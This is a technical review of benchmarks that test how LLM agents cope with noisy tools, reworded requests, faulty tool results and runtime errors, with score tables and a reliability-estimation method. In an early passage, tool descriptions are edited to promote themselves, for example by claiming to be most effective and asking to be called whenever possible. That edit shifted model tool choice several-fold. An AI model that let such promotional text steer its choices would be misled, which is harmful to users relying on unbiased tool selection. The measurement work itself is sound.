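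Before editing anything, the researchers gave the models two copies of the same tool with identical descriptions. GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first correctly in 76.7% of cases and never used the second correctly. The order of the list therefore has a large effect when two tools look equally good. In the remaining experiments, the researchers ran every case in both orders to cancel out this preference.

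The table shows how often the models used the edited tool for each use of the original:

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective and asks for use whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Says the function is actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Says Google developed it | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| Longer description | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
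| Professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Several edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

In a wider test of ten models by Faghih and colleagues, o4-mini was the most sensitive to the claim of effectiveness. It correctly used the tool with the claim in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. Adding more claims doesn't always increase a tool's use. With the combined edits, o4-mini used the edited tool in 45.4% of cases and the original in 37.8%.

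These preferences did almost no harm in the experiment because either tool could answer the request. With the claim of effectiveness, GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly in 78.9% of cases, compared with 81.0% when the two descriptions were identical. The choice would matter if the tools differed in price, coverage or access rights, though the effect might also be weaker because the model would have real differences to go on.

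A description that says a tool should always be called is promotion, which is closer to manipulation than to noise. The order of a tool list, the length of a description and a remark about maintenance all vary without anyone trying to influence a model. Neutral rewriting had little effect even when models chose between identical tools, which fits the small losses from paraphrased descriptions in AgentRobustBench. Zhou and colleagues cite this study as evidence that paraphrasing a description can change a tool's use tenfold, but the tenfold changes came from adding claims and examples.

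### When names and notes point to the wrong tool

The metadata cases make cost or speed a factor in choosing a tool. In most of the printed examples, the request includes an added sentence asking for the cheapest or quickest option. The list also includes a second version of the right tool, and the descriptions note cost or response time. The added tool's name ends in something like `_Budget` or `_Fast` for two of the types, and in a neutral `_1` for another two. For the last two, the tool that counts as correct has an abbreviated name.

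| Accuracy (%) | Average, cost | Average, speed | o4-mini, cost | o4-mini, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool has a suggestive name | 31.6 | 29.5 | 60.8 | 56.9 |
| Wrong tool has a neutral name | 41.1 | 39.9 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Right tool has an abbreviated name | 9.5 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The first two rows use the same number of cases and differ mainly in the name of the wrong tool, so they give the best estimate of how much the name matters. A suggestive name lowered the models' average score by about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues read the wrong calls and found that models chose the tool whose name suggested efficiency, with words such as "budget", even when its description listed a higher price. o4-mini showed no clear preference of this kind, as its scores with suggestive and neutral names differ by less than their margins.

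The paper gives two accounts of the tool descriptions, and whether a careful reader could do better depends on which is right. In the error analysis, the wrong tool's description lists a higher cost, so comparing the two descriptions gives the answer. But in the table of perturbations, the misleading description is on the right tool, so careful reading could lead to the wrong choice. The printed examples don't resolve this because they show only the names for this group, and they show `AddAgenda_1` as the added tool even for the types that should have suggestive names. o4-mini scored 55% to 61%, so a model can find the right tool in most of these cases, though it may have done so by preferring the plain original name.

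The abbreviated types look unfair. In one case, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the original list has a tool called `country_info.capital`. The perturbation adds `cou_info.cap` and makes it the only correct answer. ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B called `country_info.capital`, which is correct in the clean version, and scored zero. Zhou and colleagues call this name bias and say that only the description identifies the abbreviated tool. But the user didn't ask for anything cheap or fast, and the original tool is still in the list under a name that fits the question exactly. Unless its description was changed to give it a different function, a careful person would call it too. No model scored above 22% on either abbreviated type, as one would expect if the answer key were wrong.

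These two types make up 288 of the group's 696 cases. Without them, the average drop shrinks from 41 points to about 31, and o4-mini's shrinks from 33 to 13. Misleading metadata is still a serious problem for the open models, but for o4-mini it is no worse than lookalike tools.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether noise adds up by combining a typo in the request with misleading metadata. ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B scored 6.9% with or without the typo, the same as its score on one of the abbreviated types. The model already made so few correct calls that the test is weak evidence of how different kinds of noise combine.

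### Recovering from a failed call

The first call returns an error in every case in the runtime group, whereas a working service fails only occasionally. The 43.2% for o4-mini is therefore its accuracy after a failed call, and its accuracy in ordinary use would be much closer to its clean score.

Zhou and colleagues report that the type of error makes little difference compared with the choice of model. Their own tables show large differences between error types:

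| Error message | Average drop, 21 models (points) | o4-mini drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed response | 14 | 4.0 |
| Timeout | 15 | 8.5 |
| Server error | 23 | 9.5 |
| Result doesn't match the tool's stated format | 30 | 18.6 |
| Too many requests | 43 | 63.8 |
| Login refused | 49 | 61.3 |

The scorer gives credit only for making the correct call again and scores anything else as zero. This is reasonable after a malformed response, which may be a temporary fault. It makes less sense after a login is refused because the credentials are invalid or expired. The same credentials should fail again, so a good assistant would ask for new ones or call a login tool if it had one. After an error for too many requests, the right response is to wait, and a model that can't wait might sensibly tell the user to try later.

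Leaving out these two errors cuts the average drop from 29 points to 21, and o4-mini's from 28 to 10. Some of the low scores may still reflect real failures, since a model could respond to a refused login by making something up. Only reading the outputs would show how many responses were sensible.

Retrying can also do damage when a tool changes something. A request to add a lunch to a calendar may time out after the server has saved the event, and a second call would then create a duplicate. The benchmark rewards the retry because no real calendar is involved. A deployed agent should check whether the event was saved before retrying.

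A user asked ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B for an account balance and supplied the access token (a password-like code) in the request. The model's first call was correct but returned a timeout. The model then asked for the token again instead of retrying. Across the six errors, it failed 808 of 1,194 cases. It made a wrong call in 428 of them, often to the same tool with slightly altered arguments, and no usable call in the other 380.

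In a separate test, the timeout recurred when the model retried, up to three times in all. ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 47.7% with a single error to 14.6%. The standard test, with one error and one retry, therefore overstates how well this model would cope with a longer outage.

### Larger models

The 21 models include three families with several sizes each. MUA-RL and LoopTool are versions of Qwen3 trained further for tool use, so the comparison covers only Qwen3 and models derived from it. Sizes are in billions of parameters, scores are percentages and drops are in percentage points.

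| Model | Clean score | Score on all perturbed cases | Metadata drop | Runtime drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 67.3 | 44.8 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 74.9 | 52.9 | 46.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 75.4 | 52.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| MUA-RL, 8B | 67.8 | 47.9 | 40.1 | 22.9 |
| MUA-RL, 14B | 62.8 | 47.0 | 33.4 | 20.2 |
| MUA-RL, 32B | 68.3 | 52.7 | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| LoopTool, 8B | 71.4 | 47.6 | 42.9 | 29.6 |
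| LoopTool, 32B | 77.9 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 39.6 |

In each family, the 32B model scored 3 to 8 points higher than the 8B model on perturbed cases, but the metadata and runtime drops didn't shrink reliably as models got larger. Each drop has a margin of error of about 7 points, so most of the differences between neighbouring sizes could be chance. Zhou and colleagues say MUA-RL is the only family whose largest model has the smallest drops, but in the table its 14B version has smaller drops on both measures.

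A larger drop can reflect a higher starting score, so retention is a useful check. LoopTool's retention under runtime errors fell from 59% at 8B to 49% at 32B, so the larger model lost a greater share of its correct calls as well as more points. Lookalike tools were an exception to the general pattern, because the drops they caused shrank from 8B to 32B in all three families. Qwen3's drop, for example, went from 17 points to 10, though the missing cases make these figures less certain.

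Timeouts are the best test of whether larger models handle runtime errors better, because all 199 cases are included and retrying is usually sensible. Timeouts lowered Qwen3-8B's score by half a point and Qwen3-32B's by 28 points. LoopTool's score fell by 1.5 points at 8B and 24 at 32B. These differences are too large to be chance, and the objections to the results for other runtime errors don't explain them. MUA-RL-32B lost only 4 points, so a large model can learn to retry. The results don't extend to the leading commercial models of 2026, since o4-mini was the only commercial model tested.

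## Testing long tasks with faulty tool results and unclear requests

A single-call benchmark tests whether a model can cope with noise once. In a longer task, an early fault can ruin every later step, but the agent also has more chances to notice the fault and recover. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect by adding noise to existing benchmarks of longer tasks.

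### How AgentNoiseBench works

Wang and colleagues used a quarter of the tasks in τ²-Bench and VitaBench, two benchmarks where an agent talks to a simulated user. τ²-Bench, the successor to tau-bench, covers customer service for businesses such as airlines and shops. VitaBench includes food delivery and in-store services. The researchers also used 500 search questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require facts from more than one text. These questions involve no conversation, so they have noise only in the tool results.

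The types of noise come from logs of real conversations between users and agents. Wang and colleagues chose types that were common and costly, but the paper doesn't give their frequencies. In its examples, a user asks how many suitcases they can take on a flight:

| Source | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous request | Doesn't mention the user's reservation |
| User | Inconsistent request | Says the answer could be one or three |
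| User | Redundant information | Asks the same question three times |
| User | Topic drift | Also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User | Boundary probing | Asks how to avoid paying for an extra bag |
| Tool | Execution failure | "Service unavailable" |
| Tool | Incomplete response | Leaves out the cabin class |
| Tool | Erroneous output | Gives first class and three bags instead of economy and one |
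| Tool | Misleading signal | Adds that similar passengers can often bring extra bags free |
| Tool | Redundant information | Adds time stamps and a log number |

A language model writes the noise, following a set of instructions $\theta$. Wang and colleagues revised these instructions repeatedly to do as much harm as possible to a strong reference agent, $A_{\text{ref}}$, for which they used OpenAI's o3:

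$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}}, \mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}\big(\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) = 1$$

Here $x$ is a clean request or tool result, $\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)$ is the noisy version, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ is the drop in the reference agent's performance. The researchers then used the final instructions for every model.

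The condition on the right requires each task to stay solvable, so that agents don't fail because a task is impossible. This is easy to satisfy when a service is briefly unavailable, because the agent can try again. It is harder when a result is false but looks normal, because the agent can find the mistake only if a second call or the user contradicts the result. The main text doesn't explain how the generator checks that tasks stay solvable.

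Wang and colleagues also define a stricter measure of success. A task counts only if the final outcome is correct and every step $s_i$ along the way was valid:

$$\text{SGA} = \mathbb{I}_{\text{task}} \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}_{\text{step}}(s_i)$$

This excludes lucky successes, but it also seems to give a score of zero to an agent that believes a false result and later corrects its mistake. The published tables appear to use the ordinary success rate instead, averaged over four attempts at each task.

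### How an error spreads

The airline example shows how a bad result can lead to a wrong argument later. The true record for reservation WUNA5K is economy class with one bag. Suppose the user now wants to add a suitcase, and the agent has a tool that sets the new number of bags (this continuation is an illustration, not part of the benchmark). The correct total is two. An agent that received the false record, with three bags in first class, would write:

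```json
{
  "name": "update_bags",
  "arguments": { "reservation_id": "WUNA5K", "total_bags": 4, "paid_bags": 0 }
}
```

The call is valid, so checking it against the tool definition won't catch the error, and the agent confirms four bags to the user. A truncated record gives the correct number of bags but leaves out the cabin class, which may determine the fee. A careless agent would guess the value of `paid_bags` instead of looking up the reservation again. In both cases the mistake appears when the agent fills in the arguments, but it began with the previous call.

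Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied parameter errors in four older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. They sorted the errors into five types: missing information, unrequested information, invented parameter names, values that don't fit the task, and values that break the tool's format. For each model, they took 600 runs, changed the tool definitions, requests and tool results in 15 ways, and compared the new parameters with the original ones.

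When the tool definition gave the wrong data type, GPT-4o-mini supplied values that didn't fit the task in 49% of runs. The rate was similar, about 51%, when a detail was removed from the request, because the models tended to make up the missing value. Some of those failures were unavoidable, since the detail often wasn't available anywhere else.

Xiong and colleagues don't report how often a second run with no changes would differ from the first, so these rates can't be read as drops. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 20% even when only the style of the field names in a tool's results changed, for example to `userName`. Much of that 20% is probably ordinary variation between runs. If so, the wrong data type accounts for about 30 of the 49 points.

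One of their traces shows how a small error can derail a task. A user asked for the threads on page 5 of a message board. The model called `get_threads` with an invented parameter, `page_size`, and the tool returned an error that named the unexpected parameter. Instead of correcting the name, the model called `get_boards` with `page` set to 5, called `get_catalog`, and then told the user that the list was unavailable.

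Over half of the failed runs had more than one type of error. Every type except invented names tended to occur with values that didn't fit the task. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as one error leading to another. The traces support that interpretation, but errors can also occur together because they share a cause, such as a bad definition.

### Losses on the long tasks

Wang and colleagues count 24 models, but their main table has 25 rows because it lists some models both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The averages and retention figures below are calculated from that table.

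| Success rate (%) | Clean | Tool noise | Retention | User noise | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, average | 63.6 | 41.8 | 66 | 56.5 | 89 |
| VitaBench, average | 41.4 | 31.8 | 77 | 33.5 | 81 |
| Search, average | 36.4 | 29.2 | 80 | | |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1 | 56 | 30 | 54 | 50 | 89 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5.2 | 81 | 61 | 75 | 72 | 89 |
| τ²-Bench, o3 | 70 | 57 | 81 | 68 | 97 |
| τ²-Bench, Qwen3-Max with thinking | 87 | 56 | 64 | 78 | 90 |

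The paper's main result is an average accuracy drop of 20.8% relative to the clean score. The average drop in percentage points is 11.

Noise can change which model scores highest. Qwen3-Max had the highest clean score on τ²-Bench, but it lost 31 points with tool noise and scored below GPT-5.2 and o3. Small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. Nearly all the clean airline and retail scores are consistent with samples of only 12 and 28 tasks, respectively, with four attempts at each task. The published error ranges of a few points reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at those tasks, so they understate the uncertainty.

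Wang and colleagues report that tool noise did more harm than user noise on average, but the size of the gap depends on the benchmark. On τ²-Bench, tool noise lowered scores by 22 points and user noise lowered them by 7. On VitaBench, the losses were 10 and 8 points, and several models did slightly worse with user noise than with tool noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out what a user meant from general knowledge, whereas a tool result may be its only evidence about a booking or an order. Another possible explanation they mention is that the simulated user is hard to control, so the noise in the requests may have been weaker.

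Wang and colleagues tuned the noise to do harm, so these losses reflect hard noise rather than the typical noise of a deployed system. The tuning doesn't seem to have put o3 at a special disadvantage, since o3 kept a larger share of its clean score on τ²-Bench under tool noise than any other model. The generator may have found noise that is difficult for models in general, or the tuning may have achieved little. The paper's examples of user noise are quite mild, which fits the second explanation. Running the same tasks with an untuned generator would show which explanation is right.

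### Types of noise and their timing

Wang and colleagues report that contradictory requests were the most harmful kind of user noise and that ambiguous requests did limited damage. Among tool faults, they report that failed calls were the worst and incomplete results were relatively mild. Their detailed tables don't fully support these rankings, and some contain obvious errors. In the airline tables, some columns are evidently copies of others. All 16 models have exactly the same score with boundary-probing requests as with clean ones, and 15 have the same score with ambiguous requests as with misleading tool results, which are an unrelated kind of noise.

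The retail tables look more consistent, although two models' rows for user noise are almost identical. These are the average scores of 16 models with each tool fault:

| Retail tasks | Success (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.0 | |
| Redundant information | 64.8 | 7 |
| Misleading signal | 51.9 | 20 |
| Erroneous output | 47.7 | 24 |
| Incomplete response | 38.8 | 33 |
| Execution failure | 31.7 | 40 |

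Failed calls were the most harmful, as the text says, but incomplete results came second, ahead of false ones. Ambiguous requests lowered the average retail score by 18 points and contradictory ones by 14. Ambiguity did more harm than contradiction for every model, so the text ranks the two in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues also added noise at the beginning, middle or end of a task, and most models' performance fell the most when it came in the middle. They suggest that agents are still cautious at the start and have few choices left at the end, but make firm decisions in between. This explanation is plausible but untested. Another possibility is that agents use the middle of a task to look up facts they need later.

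To look for a mechanism, they measured entropy in a sample of 50 runs across six settings. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when the model is certain. In clean runs, entropy fell as the task progressed. With user noise it began unusually high, and with tool noise it stayed relatively high from the middle of the task onwards.

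These patterns fit the idea that unclear requests cause uncertainty at the start and faulty results cause it later, but they are only correlations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Low entropy also doesn't mean the agent is right. An agent that relies fully on the false baggage record may have very low entropy when it writes four bags, so an alarm based on entropy could miss the most dangerous errors.

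### Does reasoning make agents more robust?

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that thinking models are less robust in most settings. Their main table allows a fairly direct test, because eight models appear with thinking off and on (one of them, Doubao-Seed-1.6, as two separate versions). Averaged over those eight, the results are:

| | Drop, thinking off (points) | Drop, thinking on (points) | Retention, off (%) | Retention, on (%) |
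|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, tool noise | 22.9 | 22.9 | 63 | 67 |
| τ²-Bench, user noise | 7.0 | 7.1 | 89 | 90 |
| VitaBench, tool noise | 10.6 | 10.5 | 74 | 76 |
| VitaBench, user noise | 8.6 | 7.9 | 79 | 82 |
| Search, tool noise | 7.1 | 8.4 | 80 | 78 |

Drop and retention give different results on τ²-Bench with tool noise. Thinking raised the average success rate by 7.5 points with both clean and noisy tools, so the drop stayed the same while retention rose. The two measures also differ across all 25 rows, where higher clean scores go with slightly larger drops (a correlation of 0.25) but higher retention (0.53).

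Thinking hardly changed the number of points lost, so the weaker claim holds up reasonably well. The claim that thinking models are less robust holds only on the search questions. For someone choosing a model, the score under noise matters most, and on τ²-Bench with tool noise, no model scored lower with thinking on than with it off.

Wang and colleagues also read some of the runs and found cases where reasoning models treated noise as a meaningful clue and built a plausible but wrong argument on it. They attribute this to training on clean data, but the runs can't show that training caused it.

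### Newer models and recoverable faults

GPT-5.2 was the newest OpenAI model in those tests. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested later ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a benchmark called ToolBench-X. It has 1,106 tasks, most of which involve four tools. Each task contains one of five kinds of fault, and the agent can recover from all of them:

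| Fault | What happens | How to recover | Average success, 12 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value arrives in an unexpected form | Extract and convert it | 58 |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its definition | Work out what changed | 42 |
| Execution failure | A valid call times out or crashes | Retry or use another tool | 33 |
| Cross-source conflict | Two tools give incomplete or conflicting evidence | Check and reconcile them | 32 |
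| Invocation error | Software between the model and the tool drops or changes an argument | Check the inputs and rebuild the call | 26 |

Tian and colleagues were more open than Wang and colleagues about how they checked that tasks could be solved. A program ran each candidate task's clean solution and intended recovery, and reviewers spent 800 hours correcting or removing bad tasks.

The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, completed 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 45.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 42.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.0%. The much older GPT-4o completed 35.9%, so newer models had not solved the problem by mid-2026. Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B scored 41.9% with thinking and 37.2% without it, which again suggests that reasoning helps somewhat in noisy conditions.

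All of these scores come from runs with faults. Tian and colleagues also ran five models on 200 of the tasks with and without the faults, and the faults lowered scores by roughly 35 to 50 points. That is far more than the losses in AgentNoiseBench, but the tasks and faults are so different that comparing the two figures is not very informative.

The success rates for the five faults also come from different tasks, because the designers used each fault only where it suited the task, so some of the differences may come from the tasks rather than the faults. Tian and colleagues define an invocation error as one where the model chooses the right tool but the call goes wrong on its way there. They take the low score for these errors as a sign that models are bad at writing correct calls, but it is better evidence that models don't notice when a tool has received something other than what they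 sent.

After the first failed call, agents tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, and gave up immediately in fewer than 12%. Models that retried more were not clearly more successful. In almost half of the failed runs, the agent kept making calls but never recovered.

In two further experiments, Tian and colleagues tested whether agents that failed any of the 200 tasks needed more time or more information. They gave the agents either ten more rounds or a brief hint about what was wrong with the tools. The extra rounds raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and the hints raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, reached 52% with extra rounds and 84% with hints.

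The agents could apparently carry out most of the recoveries once told about the fault, so the main difficulty was diagnosis. The hints are not a practical remedy on their own, because they were given only after a failure, and writing them required knowing that the answer was wrong and why. A deployed system lacks this information unless its error messages include it.

Average success fell from 42% on tasks with up to three tools to 39% with four and 34% with five or more. Tian and colleagues see this as a sign that errors build up along the chain of tool calls. That may be true, but longer tasks are usually harder even when every tool works. To find out whether faults do more damage in longer tasks, we would need to compare how much they lower scores at each length, and the paper doesn't give fault-free scores by length.

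### When tool calling itself lowers accuracy

The tests above all compare noisy tools with clean ones. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents should use tools at all when a question contains distracting text. The researchers took school-level maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and added related but useless background, similar-looking people or objects, paraphrases, or hedges such as "reportedly". Three models solved the problems by plain reasoning and then with a calculator tool.

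| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4.1-mini, no tool | With tool | Qwen3-4B, no tool | With tool | Qwen3-32B, no tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 93.2 | 75.4 | 91.0 | 51.2 | 94.0 | 77.6 |
| With distracting text | 90.1 | 76.9 | 84.1 | 52.3 | 90.8 | 75.3 |

The models did much better without the calculator. The table shows that this loss, which Zhang and colleagues call a "tool-use tax", is just as large without distracting text, although they present it as a problem that arises with such text. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap was 17.8 points on the original problems and 13.2 on those with distracting text. The distraction mostly hurt plain reasoning and hardly affected the agents with tools.

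To find the source of the loss, they added the parts of tool calling one at a time. For GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over all versions of the problems, the changes in accuracy were:

$$\underbrace{-4.0}_{\text{tool-call format}}\ \underbrace{-\,37.9}_{\text{dummy tool}}\ \underbrace{+\,27.8}_{\text{working tool}} = -14.1$$

In the second step, the model could call a tool that returned nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues attribute the resulting loss to the calling procedure, but it must also reflect the harm done by a tool that doesn't work, which is itself a kind of tool noise. The total of 14.1 points is sound, but the split between its parts doesn't cleanly measure either cause.

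In another test, which is easier to interpret, they replaced the calculator with a tool that always returned the correct final answer. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 82.2%, compared with 90.7% for plain reasoning, so an agent can fail to use even a correct result properly.

The size of this loss depends on the task. On HotpotQA, where the tools search and read the supplied text, agents with tools were only 0.6 to 2.5 points behind plain reasoning. The maths problems are an extreme case because the models hardly needed a calculator. Plain reasoning also solved at least 89% of the problems that the working calculator had helped with. A model does need a tool to find the current weather or a customer's booking. But where it could plausibly answer without one, Zhang and colleagues' results are a good reason to run the same requests with the tools removed, since a test that only compares clean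 and noisy tools would miss this loss.

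## Estimating reliability in use from clean and noisy scores

The benchmarks described so far measure a model's accuracy under particular kinds of noise. To estimate how often the model will be right in a product, a developer also needs to know how common each kind is there. A clean score covers only one condition, in which the request is clear, the tool definitions are accurate and every tool works. Since noise seldom makes a request easier, accuracy in use is usually lower than the clean score, by an amount that varies from product to product.

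### What the Berkeley leaderboard holds constant

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which supplied some of AgentRobustBench's cases, is a public ranking of models by the accuracy of their tool calls. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, give two reasons, both unrelated to noise, why no standard test existed before: it is hard to decide whether a call is valid, and it is hard to collect varied functions from real software.

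Zhou and colleagues list BFCL's third version among the benchmarks that test only such clean conditions. The requests also contain most of the information the model needs. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that none of the tasks in the first two versions, and 15.7% of those in the third, depend on information from earlier in the conversation. Constant conditions make the ranking fair, but scores can fall when the conditions change, as they did when Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reworded BFCL requests and added related tools.

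The current version of the leaderboard, version 4, adds tests of web search, memory and format sensitivity, which is how much a model's accuracy depends on the layout of its prompt. Gorilla, the project behind the leaderboard, announced it in July 2025. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation for a program that runs the benchmark, lists the same three tests. The web search test also includes recovery from errors. These additions are useful, but a model that handles any prompt layout can still follow a false description or choose a lookalike tool.

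### Weighting each condition by its frequency

A better estimate of accuracy in use weights the accuracy in each condition by how often that condition occurs:

$$A_{\text{use}} = \sum_c f_c A_c$$

Here $A_c$ is the accuracy in condition $c$, and $f_c$ is the share of requests in that condition. The shares must add up to 1, so a request with both a typo and a failed call needs a condition of its own. If $D_c$ is the drop in condition $c$, the clean score is too high by:

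$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{use}} = \sum_c f_c D_c$$

The table applies this to o4-mini's scores on AgentRobustBench. The frequencies are assumptions for the sake of the example, not measurements.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Assumed frequency (%) | Frequency × drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.9 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Reworded text | 66.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Lookalike tools | 55.1 | 15.7 | 4 | 0.6 |
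| Misleading metadata | 38.2 | 32.6 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Runtime error | 43.2 | 27.6 | 3 | 0.8 |
| All requests | 68.0 | | 100 | 2.9 |

The estimate is 68.0%, so the clean score would overstate this imaginary product's reliability by about 3 points. Misleading metadata and runtime errors affect only 6% of its requests but cause about 60% of that difference. If half of the requests were clean, with 20% reworded and 10% in each of the other conditions, the estimate would fall to 62%.

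On the perturbed cases alone, o4-mini scored 50.2%, 21 points below its clean score. That figure is also a weighted average, but the benchmark's design sets the weights. About 34% of the cases have a runtime error, 24% have lookalike tools, 23% have reworded text and 20% have misleading metadata. These shares depend on how many types of perturbation Zhou and colleagues put in each group and how many cases each type applied to. They don't describe any product's traffic, so 50.2% is useful for comparing models but not for predicting accuracy in use.

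Weighting each drop by how often its condition occurs also limits the effect of a doubtful test result on the estimate when the condition is rare. Two of the metadata types and two of the runtime errors have questionable scoring rules, and without them o4-mini's drops shrink to 13 and 10 points. With the same assumed frequencies, the clean score would then be 1.8 points too high instead of 2.9.

In this example, the choice of test cases matters more than either correction. o4-mini's clean score has a margin of 6.3 points either way, which covers only chance variation among requests like those in the benchmark. A developer's own requests may be easier or harder. Testing the model on a few hundred of them would probably improve the estimate more than refining the frequencies would.

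### Measuring the frequencies

Runtime errors are the easiest to count. A developer can draw a random sample of logged calls and read the results, including those without an error flag, since many servers don't set one. If 3% of 1,000 sampled calls failed, the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%. With a drop of about 28 points, misjudging that rate by one percentage point changes the estimate by only 0.3 points. The type of error can matter more: at a frequency of 3%, timeouts would lower o4-mini's score by about 0.3 points and rate-limit errors by about 1.9.

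People can label typos and unclear requests in the same sample. Noise in tool definitions has to be counted differently, because the same definitions go out with every request. Suppose a shop's assistant has two easily confused refund tools, and 30% of requests need one of them. The frequency of that condition is then 30%, even though only one pair of tools is confusing. With o4-mini's average drop for lookalike tools, that pair alone would lower estimated reliability by 4.7 points, more than all the noise in the earlier example.

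Some problems don't show up in logs. The unfiltered NetBox records, for example, would look normal there. To find such cases, someone has to compare the tool's definition with what its code does, or check the answers users received.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that such frequencies are well defined for agents. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Calculating it requires an operational profile, which is the distribution of demands the system will face. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent has no fixed profile because it can encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed. They also argue that the meaning of "failure" is unclear, because an agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route.

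This is a strong objection to giving a general-purpose model a single reliability figure. It is weaker for a company with one tool list and a log of its customers' requests, because the company can estimate its own profile for the past month. The company would have to measure the profile again when its tools or customers change.

### From one call to ten

Many tasks need several calls, and a small difference per call can become a large one over the whole task. If every call has probability $p$ of being right and the results are independent, the probability that $n$ calls are all right is $p^n$:

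| Accuracy per call (%) | Ten calls all correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 99 | 90 |
| 96 | 66 |
| 70.9 (o4-mini, clean) | 3.2 |
| 68.0 (o4-mini, estimate above) | 2.1 |
| 50.2 (o4-mini, perturbed cases) | 0.1 |

If a model is right on 99% of clean calls and that score overstates its reliability in use by 3 points per call, the overstatement grows to 24 points over ten calls. The figures for o4-mini are much too pessimistic to be forecasts, because they assume that every task needs ten calls as hard as the benchmark's and that the agent can never correct a mistake.

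They also assume that errors are independent, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a model makes 90% of its calls correctly. If its errors are independent, it completes only 35% of ten-call tasks without an error. If all its errors instead fall in the one task in ten that depends entirely on a tool with a false description, it completes 90%, with the same accuracy per call. Noise in definitions tends to produce the second pattern, because a bad definition repeatedly affects calls to the same tool but doesn't affect tasks that don't use it.

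Other kinds of dependence make long tasks harder. A false result can corrupt the arguments of later calls, as in the airline baggage example. Yu and colleagues report that models tend to repeat their earlier behaviour, so one that has just called a tool is more likely to call another when it should simply answer.

The WildToolBench benchmark can be used to check the independence assumption. It has 256 conversations with four tasks each, and a conversation counts as correct only if all four tasks are. Gemini 2.0 Thinking had the best result, with 61.04% of tasks and 14.45% of conversations correct. Multiplying its accuracies on the first, second, third and fourth tasks gives 13.0%, close to the actual figure. For the 16 models in the WildToolBench paper's main table, the same calculation gives an average of 7.7%, compared with an actual average of 9.7%. Assuming independence therefore gave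 slightly low estimates here, but four tasks are too few to show how well the assumption holds over ten or twenty calls.

Longer tasks are also more likely to include noise. If 3% of calls return a runtime error and the errors are independent, 26% of ten-call tasks will include at least one. An estimate of reliability on whole tasks should therefore combine accuracy per task with the share of tasks that contain noise. Using the noise rate per call instead would understate the loss in accuracy.

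### Why no model passed 15% on WildToolBench

Yu and colleagues tested 57 models, and none got more than 15% of the conversations right. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made progress look greater than it was. The 15% figure measures success on whole conversations rather than single requests, and it is low partly because all four tasks in a conversation must succeed.

Yu and colleagues modelled the tasks on three habits that they found in user logs and that cause trouble. Users combine several simple demands in one message, leave out details that they gave earlier, and switch between tasks, questions and small talk. Language models then played the user and the assistant to produce the conversations, using sets of public tools that the researchers had checked and cleaned. People inspected every tool call and labelled the correct ones.

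Tasks fall into four equally common types, with these results for the best model:

| What the task needs | Gemini 2.0 Thinking (%) |
|---|---|
| One tool call | 56.64 |
| Several tool calls | 40.23 |
| A question to the user | 52.34 |
| An answer without any tool | 94.92 |
| All tasks | 61.04 |

The overall score weights each of the four rows at 25%. These equal weights are a design choice, and few products are likely to have exactly that mix, although Yu and colleagues say that sampling examples from the logs gave their scenarios the same distribution as real use. Someone who runs an order-lookup assistant would do better to weight the four rows by how often each case occurs in their own product.

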